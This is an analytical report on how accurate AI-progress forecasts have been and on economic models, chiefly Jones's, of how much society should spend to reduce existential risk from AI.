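*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025. None did, but forecasts of 60% should fail four times in ten, so he may have been perfectly calibrated. If another forecaster had said 10%, they would have given the failure a 90% chance, compared with McLau's 40%. That ratio of a little over two to one would be only weak evidence in favour of the other forecaster.

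Detecting even a fairly large bias takes many questions. If events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 70% of the time, the analyst needs about 80 independent questions before the ten-point gap is twice the sampling error.

AI forecasters rarely have 80 independent questions, because one advance can settle several at once. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on a coding benchmark from 55% to 71.7% and on a mathematics benchmark from 2% to 24%. The formula used earlier for repeated attempts implies that any number of outcomes with an average correlation of *ρ* carry no more information than 1/*ρ* independent ones. If AI outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them carry less information than ten independent ones.

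The outcomes also come from only a few measurement programmes. Costa calculated that the results in his audit are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size.

### METR's 2025 trend after a year

METR's original study put the doubling time of the 50% time horizon at about 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, so the trend predicts

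*60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes*

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12. Growing from 1 hour to 12 takes 3.6 doublings, so the doubling time over the year was about 97 days, less than half the forecast.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, but the whole interval, from 5 to 66 hours, lies above the forecast. A more serious caveat is that METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its curve-fitting in March, so the forecast and the outcome are based on different versions of the test. The correction changed recent horizons by at most a third of a doubling, much less than the 1.9 doublings by which the forecast missed.

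The new suite could explain more of the gap between the forecast and METR's measurement. Costa's central estimate was that one doubling on the old suite equals 1.206 doublings on the new one, which would raise the forecast to 4.0 hours. The top of his interval, 1.39, would raise it to 5.0 hours, just reaching the bottom of METR's range. The trend was therefore almost certainly too slow, but the size of the error is uncertain.

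GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives a similar result. The old trend had reached only 6.4 hours by then, but the model's reported horizon was about a work week. This is hardly a second test, because both comparisons start from the same model and cover much the same period of rapid progress.

The ECI was easier to extrapolate. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the index had risen 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below Astra's actual score. The slower rate from before April 2024 would have given 160. METR's 207-day figure also included years of slower progress, so the choice of period probably mattered more than the choice of index.

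In late 2025, Ho and colleagues made a longer forecast, projecting that their version of the index would rise by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and reach about 4.4 in October 2028. That rate is 13 to 16 points a year on the published scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used to set the scale. The published index has since risen by nearly 16 points a year, so the forecast is about right or slightly low so far.

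### What the 2025 survey got right

The AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores more accurately than risk levels. The table compares their median forecasts with a naive forecast of no change from the best scores after o3's announcement.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Error if no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
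| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

Forecasting skill was about 95% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but only 23% on SWE-bench Verified, where the respondents' forecasts were too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held the SWE-bench score down, citing analyses that put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests a higher rate. It found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, too low for a forecast of 88% to come true.

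A forecast of no change is also easy to beat in a fast-moving field. A fairer test would compare the forecasts with an extrapolation of each benchmark's trend, but some of these benchmarks had only a few months of results in late 2024. Respondents who extrapolated RE-Bench got different answers depending on which data they used.

The errors were larger for forecasts of wider effects, with some forecasts too low and others too high. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, since the true level at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans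 to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

The forecasters were an unusual group, recruited by the AI Digest mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. One year of benchmark forecasts therefore gave almost no help in deciding whose long-range view to believe.

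### Expert panels and Metaculus

The best older record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored far above the forecasts on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

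The superforecasters evidently made this error despite their strong record elsewhere. They usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for wars and elections but may have led them to underestimate a technology that was speeding up.

FRI's current panel seems to be repeating the mistake. Its median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming benchmark, was 14%, and models have since reached 33%. That score comes from one set of problems and might have been different on another. But a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

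The panel's median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May, so the forecast implies only 10% more growth in nearly eight months. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey ran between 20 April and 11 May. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, so most panellists probably answered without seeing that result. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate now reported for METR's newest results, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The question remains open until 31 December, but the forecast is very likely too low.

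Metaculus has a more mixed record. Its forecast date for the first general AI system has moved thirty years earlier since 2020, so its first forecasts now look much too late. Its date for weakly general AI, an easier milestone, has moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026, so some forecasters seem to have expected it too soon. Neither question has resolved, so these revisions show only that today's forecasters disagree with earlier ones, and today's may be wrong too.

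### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also did the main check of its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. It reached that level in October, taking six months instead of two, so its pace was about one-third.

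The published figure, about 65% of the predicted pace, depends on how the team averaged. The 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven concerned computing power, which the team considers less informative than capability itself, so it averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58–66%. The reasoning is sensible, but the team chose the categories after seeing the outcomes, and the published figure would have been 10 to 20 points higher without the categories.

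Accuracy varied across the components. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. For the 80% time horizon, the result depends on which of the team's trajectories is used for comparison. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the team had originally published, which contained a graphing error.

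The prediction of how much AI would speed up software research received the lowest grade, only 17%. After Second Thoughts criticised this figure, one of the graders replied that it mostly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, which would mean the team had misjudged the scenario's starting point as well as the pace of change. The scenario's qualitative predictions did better. AI agents were unreliable but useful in 2025, as it had described, although the leading company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals rather than the predicted three to nine.

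In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, but it had also changed what it graded. It had removed some predictions with old dates, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that reality had fallen well short of, and had split AI's effect on research into public and internal figures. It also recorded clear misses for mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects, and public concern about AI had not grown in the survey the team had chosen. The difference between these grades matters for planning because the team expected AI to automate coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

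An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. That delay is equivalent to 83% of the predicted pace, because the scenario came out in early April and events it placed within five months took six.

Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the AI Futures Project's November response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR is right, AI is now accelerating AI research five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration about a 4% chance. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can do all AI research, from around 2030 to 2027. The scenario was too fast on most of its numbers for 2025 but may be too slow on the feedback loop that drives its plot, so a single pace can't represent both.

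The team's newer forecasts will be harder to score because, since August, they have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Several laboratories paused training or delayed releases in 2026. If a forecast date passes without the event, the team can reasonably say that the condition failed, and a grader would have to estimate how much the pauses slowed development.

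### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some of the clearest misses come from people who build AI. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year, and *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, and his company did not have one by then. Such statements attract attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor sample of what developers expected.

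Anthropic made a bolder forecast, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, which is now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% under a more precise definition, though it gave the company some credit for making a forecast. According to METR's assessment, AI still cannot make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so Anthropic's date is probably too early.

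Sceptics of fast timelines have also been wrong, by expecting too little progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. He now thinks the ratio is around 20, and possibly well above 100. Zvi adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

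### AI systems as forecasters

If AI could forecast its own progress well, funders could cheaply get thousands of forecasts. On general questions, AI is now close to skilled people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of questions about future events. On one set of questions, the superforecasters' median answers had a Brier score of 0.111, better than the public's 0.145. The AI system did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions drawn from prediction markets.

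AI systems have done less well against human forecasters in live tests than in backtests, where they answer questions whose outcomes are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly Metaculus tournaments, and were still ahead of any individual system in May 2026, although the systems were improving steadily. Most claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters come from backtests, where information about the answer can leak in through the system's training or a web search. Live questions prevent this but take months to resolve.

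Forecasting scientific progress seems to be harder for AI. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 17,429 questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches would produce an advance. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted later dates than the actual ones, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

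These results are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues built the questions from published work, so every genuine advance in the test had happened by March 2026. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a sample, since it leaves out the advances that took longer. The window was also short for GPT-5.4, whose training data ended in August 2025, so any later advance had to occur within seven months to count.

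The models also did little better on yes-or-no questions about advances from before their training cutoffs, with GPT-5.4 scoring about 50%. Their failures on future events may therefore have as much to do with missing knowledge or finely worded questions as with poor foresight. In a smaller experiment, searching the literature from before the cutoff improved the forecasts but did not remove the errors.

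None of these tests scores forecasts of frontier AI capability separately, and models newer than GPT-5.4 are now available. A funder who wants to use AI forecasts of AI progress should first test several systems on questions that haven't yet been resolved, and compare their scores with those of a simple trend extrapolation.

### The record by method

The last column of the table counts outcomes with an obvious shared cause as one test. These counts are judgments, and some are generous.

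| Method | Quantity | Horizon | Error | Direction | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 207-day trend | 50% time horizon | 1 year | 3.2 hours forecast, about 12 measured | Too slow | 1 |
| ECI trend since April 2024 | Best ECI score | 10 months | 1 point | Slightly slow | 1 |
| AI Digest survey | Five benchmarks | 1 year | 0.7 to 20 percentage points on four; 0.03 on RE-Bench | Four too low, one too high | About 2 |
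| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three companies | 1 year | $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion reached | Too low | 1 |
| FRI tournament of 2022 | Three AI benchmarks | Up to 3 years | Large | Too low | 1 or 2 |
| FRI panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Months | 14% forecast, 33% reached | Too low | 1 |
| FRI panel | 80% time horizon | To end of 2026 | Open; 91% of the forecast reached by May | Probably too low | 0 |
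| *AI 2027* | Fifteen quantities for 2025 | Up to 9 months | About 65% of the forecast pace, or 75–84% without categories | Too fast | 3 or 4 |
| Developers' public predictions | Human-level AI or similar | About 1 year | Events did not happen | Too fast | 2 or 3, hand-picked |
| AI systems | Dates of scientific advances | Months to years | 5 to 36 months on average | Too late, partly because of the sample | Several, few about AI |

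The table can't show whether trends predict better than experts, because the two rarely forecast the same thing over the same period. The forecasts from METR's trend and FRI's panel were both too low on time horizons, but they used different success rates and starting dates. An analyst can make extrapolation look excellent by picking the ECI trend, or poor by picking METR's.

The record is also a poor basis for ranking forecasters. Superforecasters were less accurate than subject experts on AI in 2022, but only on a few benchmarks whose scores rose together. Respondents with short timelines and those with long timelines did equally well in 2025. *AI 2027* predicted time horizons more accurately than METR's trend if judged by the team's central trajectory, but its advantage shrinks if judged by the curve it published. AI systems and human experts have not yet answered the same large set of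 unresolved questions about AI capability.

Most errors in the benchmark and revenue forecasts were underestimates, while announcements of human-level AI came too early. A funder could reasonably shift a panel's benchmark forecasts upward, but a handful of related outcomes isn't enough to determine by how much. The AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, and those questions resolve on 31 December.

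## Calculating how much to spend on safety

Economists' standard rule for budgeting against a deadly risk is to keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this rule to human extinction from AI. His benchmark is Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones takes the Covid response to suggest how much a rich country will give up to avoid a small chance of death, but he doesn't claim that it was the right size.

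### The choice between consumption and safety

The model has one typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The chance of extinction, *δ(x)*, falls as spending rises, and the danger comes once, at the end of the period. The person maximises

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

where *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consumption now, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of life if everyone survives, and *β* is a discount for having to wait. This person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

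At the best level of spending,

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c × u′(c)* turns this into a formula for the budget. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, then *x / c* equals *s / (1 − s)*, and

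*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v*

Here *η* is the elasticity of the risk, or the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by their annual consumption. If that value is $10 million and consumption is the US average of $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180.

For a rough lower bound, Jones uses a 1% risk and an elasticity of 0.01. The elasticity is very low. Doubling the safety budget would cut the risk by only about 0.7%, from 1% to 0.993%. Even so, the formula gives

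*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

of GDP, or about $520 billion for the United States. In his January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

### Jones's risk function and results

To get a full answer, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to spending. He uses

*δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × exp(−αx)*

where *δ₀* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how quickly money removes that share. Since *α* is hard to picture, he derives it from *ξ*, the fraction of the avoidable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. If the danger is *T* years away, *α* equals −*T* × ln(1 − *ξ*).

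At baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, a year's GDP eliminates half of that half, and the danger is ten years away. Spending a whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also reduces *v*, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. This and a 1% annual discount bring *v* down from 180 to about 122. He assumes that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, with *u′(c)* equal to 1/*c*². If income is 1, the condition for the best budget becomes

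*exp(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)²*

and both sides equal about 3 when *x* is 15.8%. Jones therefore recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Spending per year (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
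| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The budget falls when spending is either much less or much more effective than at baseline. When it is much more effective, a smaller amount achieves most of the possible risk reduction, so a funder who learns that safety research works better than expected shouldn't automatically spend more on it.

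In the 10 million simulations mentioned in the first section, Jones drew each uncertain input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, *ξ* from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

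These simulation results are all the same in the January and March drafts and in the slides Jones presented in August 2025. Jones again concludes in the abstract of his 2025 chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP annually is justified in most of the cases he considers.

### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. Jones shows that this happens when, approximately,

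*ξ × T × W < 1*

where *W* is what a person would pay to eliminate all the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. At baseline *W* is 0.005 × 122, or about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or a year's GDP is only a fifth as effective, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best budget drops from 15.8% of GDP to nothing.

If the best budget is zero only because spending is ineffective, a funder would still want to find out whether some other kind of work would help.

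### One budget for many possible worlds

The average of Jones's 10 million budgets is not the best budget for a government that is as uncertain about the inputs as he is. Each budget is the best one for a particular set of inputs, but the government has to choose before it knows which set is true. Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The best budget is 0% of GDP in the first case and 23.2% in the second, for an average of 11.6%. But a government that doesn't know which case it is in faces an overall risk of 1%, for which the best budget is 15.8%. The average is too low because doubling the risk from 1% to 2% less than doubles the best budget.

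Jones doesn't calculate the best single budget for his distributions, but his equations make it possible. The following calculation is new, and it fixes the period at ten years. He draws the inputs independently, so the initial risk, the removable share and the value of life enter only through their averages, which are 1%, one half and about 122. Effectiveness enters through the exponential. If *ξ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of *α × exp(−αx)* is 10 / (1 + 10*x*)². The condition for the best budget is then

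*1 / (1 − x)² = 0.005 × 122 × 10 / (1 + 10x)²*

*(1 + 10x) / (1 − x) = √6.1 = 2.47*

*x = 1.47 / 12.47 = 11.8%*

or about 12% of GDP a year. Stopping *ξ* at 0.99, as Jones does, hardly changes this. Letting the period vary between 5 and 20 years, which makes the comparison with his 8.1% fairer, gives about 10.6%.

The choice of ranges matters more than the method of averaging. A uniform range from 0% to 2% implies only a 5% chance that the risk is below 0.1%, although many sceptics would put it there. If the risk instead lies between 0.01% and 2%, with every tenfold range within those limits equally likely, the average risk falls from 1% to 0.38%, and the best single budget for a ten-year period falls from 12% to 4.5% of GDP. No data favour one distribution over the other.

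### A problem with the units

Jones's baseline budget is too large on his own assumptions. The budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which costs 158% of one year's GDP in total and removes only two-thirds of the avoidable risk. He values removing all of that risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Per person, spending a full year's consumption, $56,000, reduces the chance of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life.

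The March draft seems to measure income in two different units. It uses an income of 1 to mean ten years of GDP when calculating what spending achieves, but one year's consumption when valuing a life at 180 times income. Using ten-year units throughout divides the value of life by ten. This correction is a new calculation and doesn't come from Jones or the economists who discussed his paper.

With the correction, the best budget is zero at baseline and in more than four-fifths of the simulated cases. The best single budget under Jones's distributions is also zero. In the formula, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so his ten-year results still hold for risks ten times as large. His 8.3% is the best budget for a 5% risk, and his 15.8% is the best for a 10% risk. Those two risks match the median answers in the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024.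 If the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, the best single budget is about 6.4% of GDP a year.

Even a 1% risk can justify spending if the money reduces risk more effectively than Jones's baseline assumes. If a tenth of a year's GDP could remove half of the avoidable risk, the corrected model would recommend spending 2% of GDP a year. Spread over a decade, his lower bound of 1.8% of GDP is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion a year for the United States, nearly 30 times the safety grants expected for 2026. Jones may well be correct that society spends too little, but that conclusion depends on a larger risk or more effective spending than his baseline assumes.

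### How effective is the spending?

Nobody has measured *η* or *ξ*. Lashkari questions the elasticity of 0.01 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, and Jones ends his August slides by asking which mitigation strategies work. Asking what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve doesn't help much, because no country has ever spent close to that amount on it.

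Jones's baseline implies very poor returns on the first few billion dollars. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so a $5 billion programme would remove about 0.006% of the total risk. The pessimistic version of the $5 billion programme in the first section removed 0.5%, which is about 80 times as much. Both numbers are guesses, but Jones's curve also has only one parameter for speed, so it can't represent a field in which a few cheap measures help a lot and further progress is difficult. In such a field, a modest budget could be much better than either zero or 15% of GDP.

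Funders spending on Jones's scale might also run out of useful things to buy. One percent of US GDP is $290 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing power, that would pay for 290,000 people, while Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff at four leading laboratories. Inexperienced staff and hurried projects would probably achieve less per dollar than today's small field does.

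Jones can reply that mitigation doesn't have to mean research. His slides mention slowing down, or concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. His model counts the output lost in a slowdown as spending, just as it counts output lost during Covid, and a slowdown could easily cost 1% of GDP without adding any researchers. But these measures also change how fast AI develops, which the model holds fixed. Lashkari makes this objection about mitigation proposals in general, most of which would affect AI development as well as safety. The model also leaves out the possibility that some safety work increases the danger.

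Treating the whole decade as one period means that a dollar spent in the first year counts the same as one spent in the ninth, although early research can guide later work and late research can use better AI models. It also assumes that the government learns nothing during the decade that might change its budget. Lashkari suggests a model in which decisions and information about the danger develop together. The next section compares yearly schedules.

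He also asks whether society should plan for the worst plausible probabilities instead of average ones. Doing so wouldn't necessarily increase the budget. If the worst case is that AI is very dangerous and money can't reduce the risk, a planner who prepares only for that case will spend nothing.

### Can the value of a life be stretched to extinction?

Government agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks. If workers each accept $1,000 less in wages to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 workers give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies this $10 million figure to a risk of 1%, which is a hundred times larger. At that rate, avoiding the risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which few people could pay, since GDP per person is about $85,000. The model partly allows for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more.

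Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) questions whether a society would pay as much to prevent everyone's death as the total it would pay to save each person separately. Some people think extinction is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths because it also prevents future generations from existing. Others might think it is less bad because nobody would be left to grieve.

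Chevalier uses asteroid deflection to estimate what governments actually pay to save a life. She estimates that US work on this has reduced the chance that an asteroid kills the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. If the lower value reflected what Americans really want, the case for spending on AI safety would be ten times weaker.

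Low government spending on asteroid defence probably doesn't mean that the public places little value on it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. Governments may spend too little because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge or because other countries also benefit. Chevalier accepts that Jones's numbers may describe what society should spend. Her evidence is better suited to predicting what governments will do, and it suggests they will spend too little.

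### The cost-benefit case for a specific package

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* avoids some of these difficulties by valuing a specific package of measures to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assumes that the package lowers the chance of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

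The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying even if we count only the benefits to them.

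Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with today's evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. Also, at most $10 billion of the package goes to AI research and governance, while most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, so someone could accept the calculation and still doubt that AI safety spending works.

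However, their figures can be used to test whether the AI portion alone breaks even, without estimating an elasticity. If lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers that chance by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also explain why the returns should fall as the budget grows. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25. The same should be true of AI safety measures that protect against different steps of one disaster. So even if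 the first $10 billion of spending passes a cost-benefit test, the next $100 billion may not.

### Counting other people's lives

Jones's model assumes that the typical person cares only about themselves, but governments pay to save strangers abroad. An extension of the model adds foreign aid as a third use of income, alongside consumption and AI safety. It infers from aid budgets how much consumption a country will give up to save lives elsewhere, then applies the same concern to the roughly 8 billion people whom AI safety would protect. This raises the recommended safety budget from 1.8% to 4% of GDP.

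The argument rests on consistency, so people can accept it without adopting a new moral view. But countries also give aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons, so the extension has to count only the aid meant to save lives. It also uses the same elasticity of 0.01. If safety spending is ten times less effective than that implies, the estimate is small, and adding concern for foreigners raises it only somewhat.

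Jones values a life at $10 million, which is what Americans would give up to protect their own lives. A government needs this figure to decide how much its citizens should sacrifice for their own safety. *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) discusses the natural objection that effective charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, or 2,000 times less. That lower figure is the cost of saving somebody else's life.

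An altruistic donor should compare what it costs to save a life through each option. If Shulman and Thornley's package reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 per life. On either estimate, a donor who counts only present lives would save more of them per dollar by giving to the charities, at least until the charities run out of good uses for the money. To prefer AI safety, this donor would need to find a programme several times more cost-effective than the package as a whole, or to value future generations.

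### Weighing AI's benefits against its risks

The spending model assumes that AI will arrive anyway. In earlier work, Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) restates that earlier model and its central numbers. In that model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a year of life in the United States is currently worth about six years of consumption.

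Using AI for one more year therefore raises consumption by 10% but adds a 1% risk of extinction. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, goes up by one each time consumption is multiplied by 2.72. It takes 40 years to rise from six to ten, by which time people are 55 times richer. The chance that humanity survives those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so on these assumptions people should accept a 33% risk of extinction.

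The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. If it diminishes somewhat faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, according to Jones's slides. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%, even with strongly diminishing returns. A selfish person doesn't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so if AI prevents most disease, that can make up for a considerable risk of catastrophe. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake would reject this reasoning.

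Jones's 2024 model also lets people choose only between using AI with its risks and doing without the growth. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of the model, lets society pause deployment to work on safety, and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. If safety research can lower the risk during a delay of a few years, neither accepting a 33% risk nor giving up AI permanently is the best choice.

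Other economists reach different conclusions about speed. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be safer, because a wealthier society can afford more protection and gets through the dangerous period sooner. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that delay can be best when the harm from a new technology is irreversible. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, sets out a richer framework for weighing AI's benefits against existential catastrophe.

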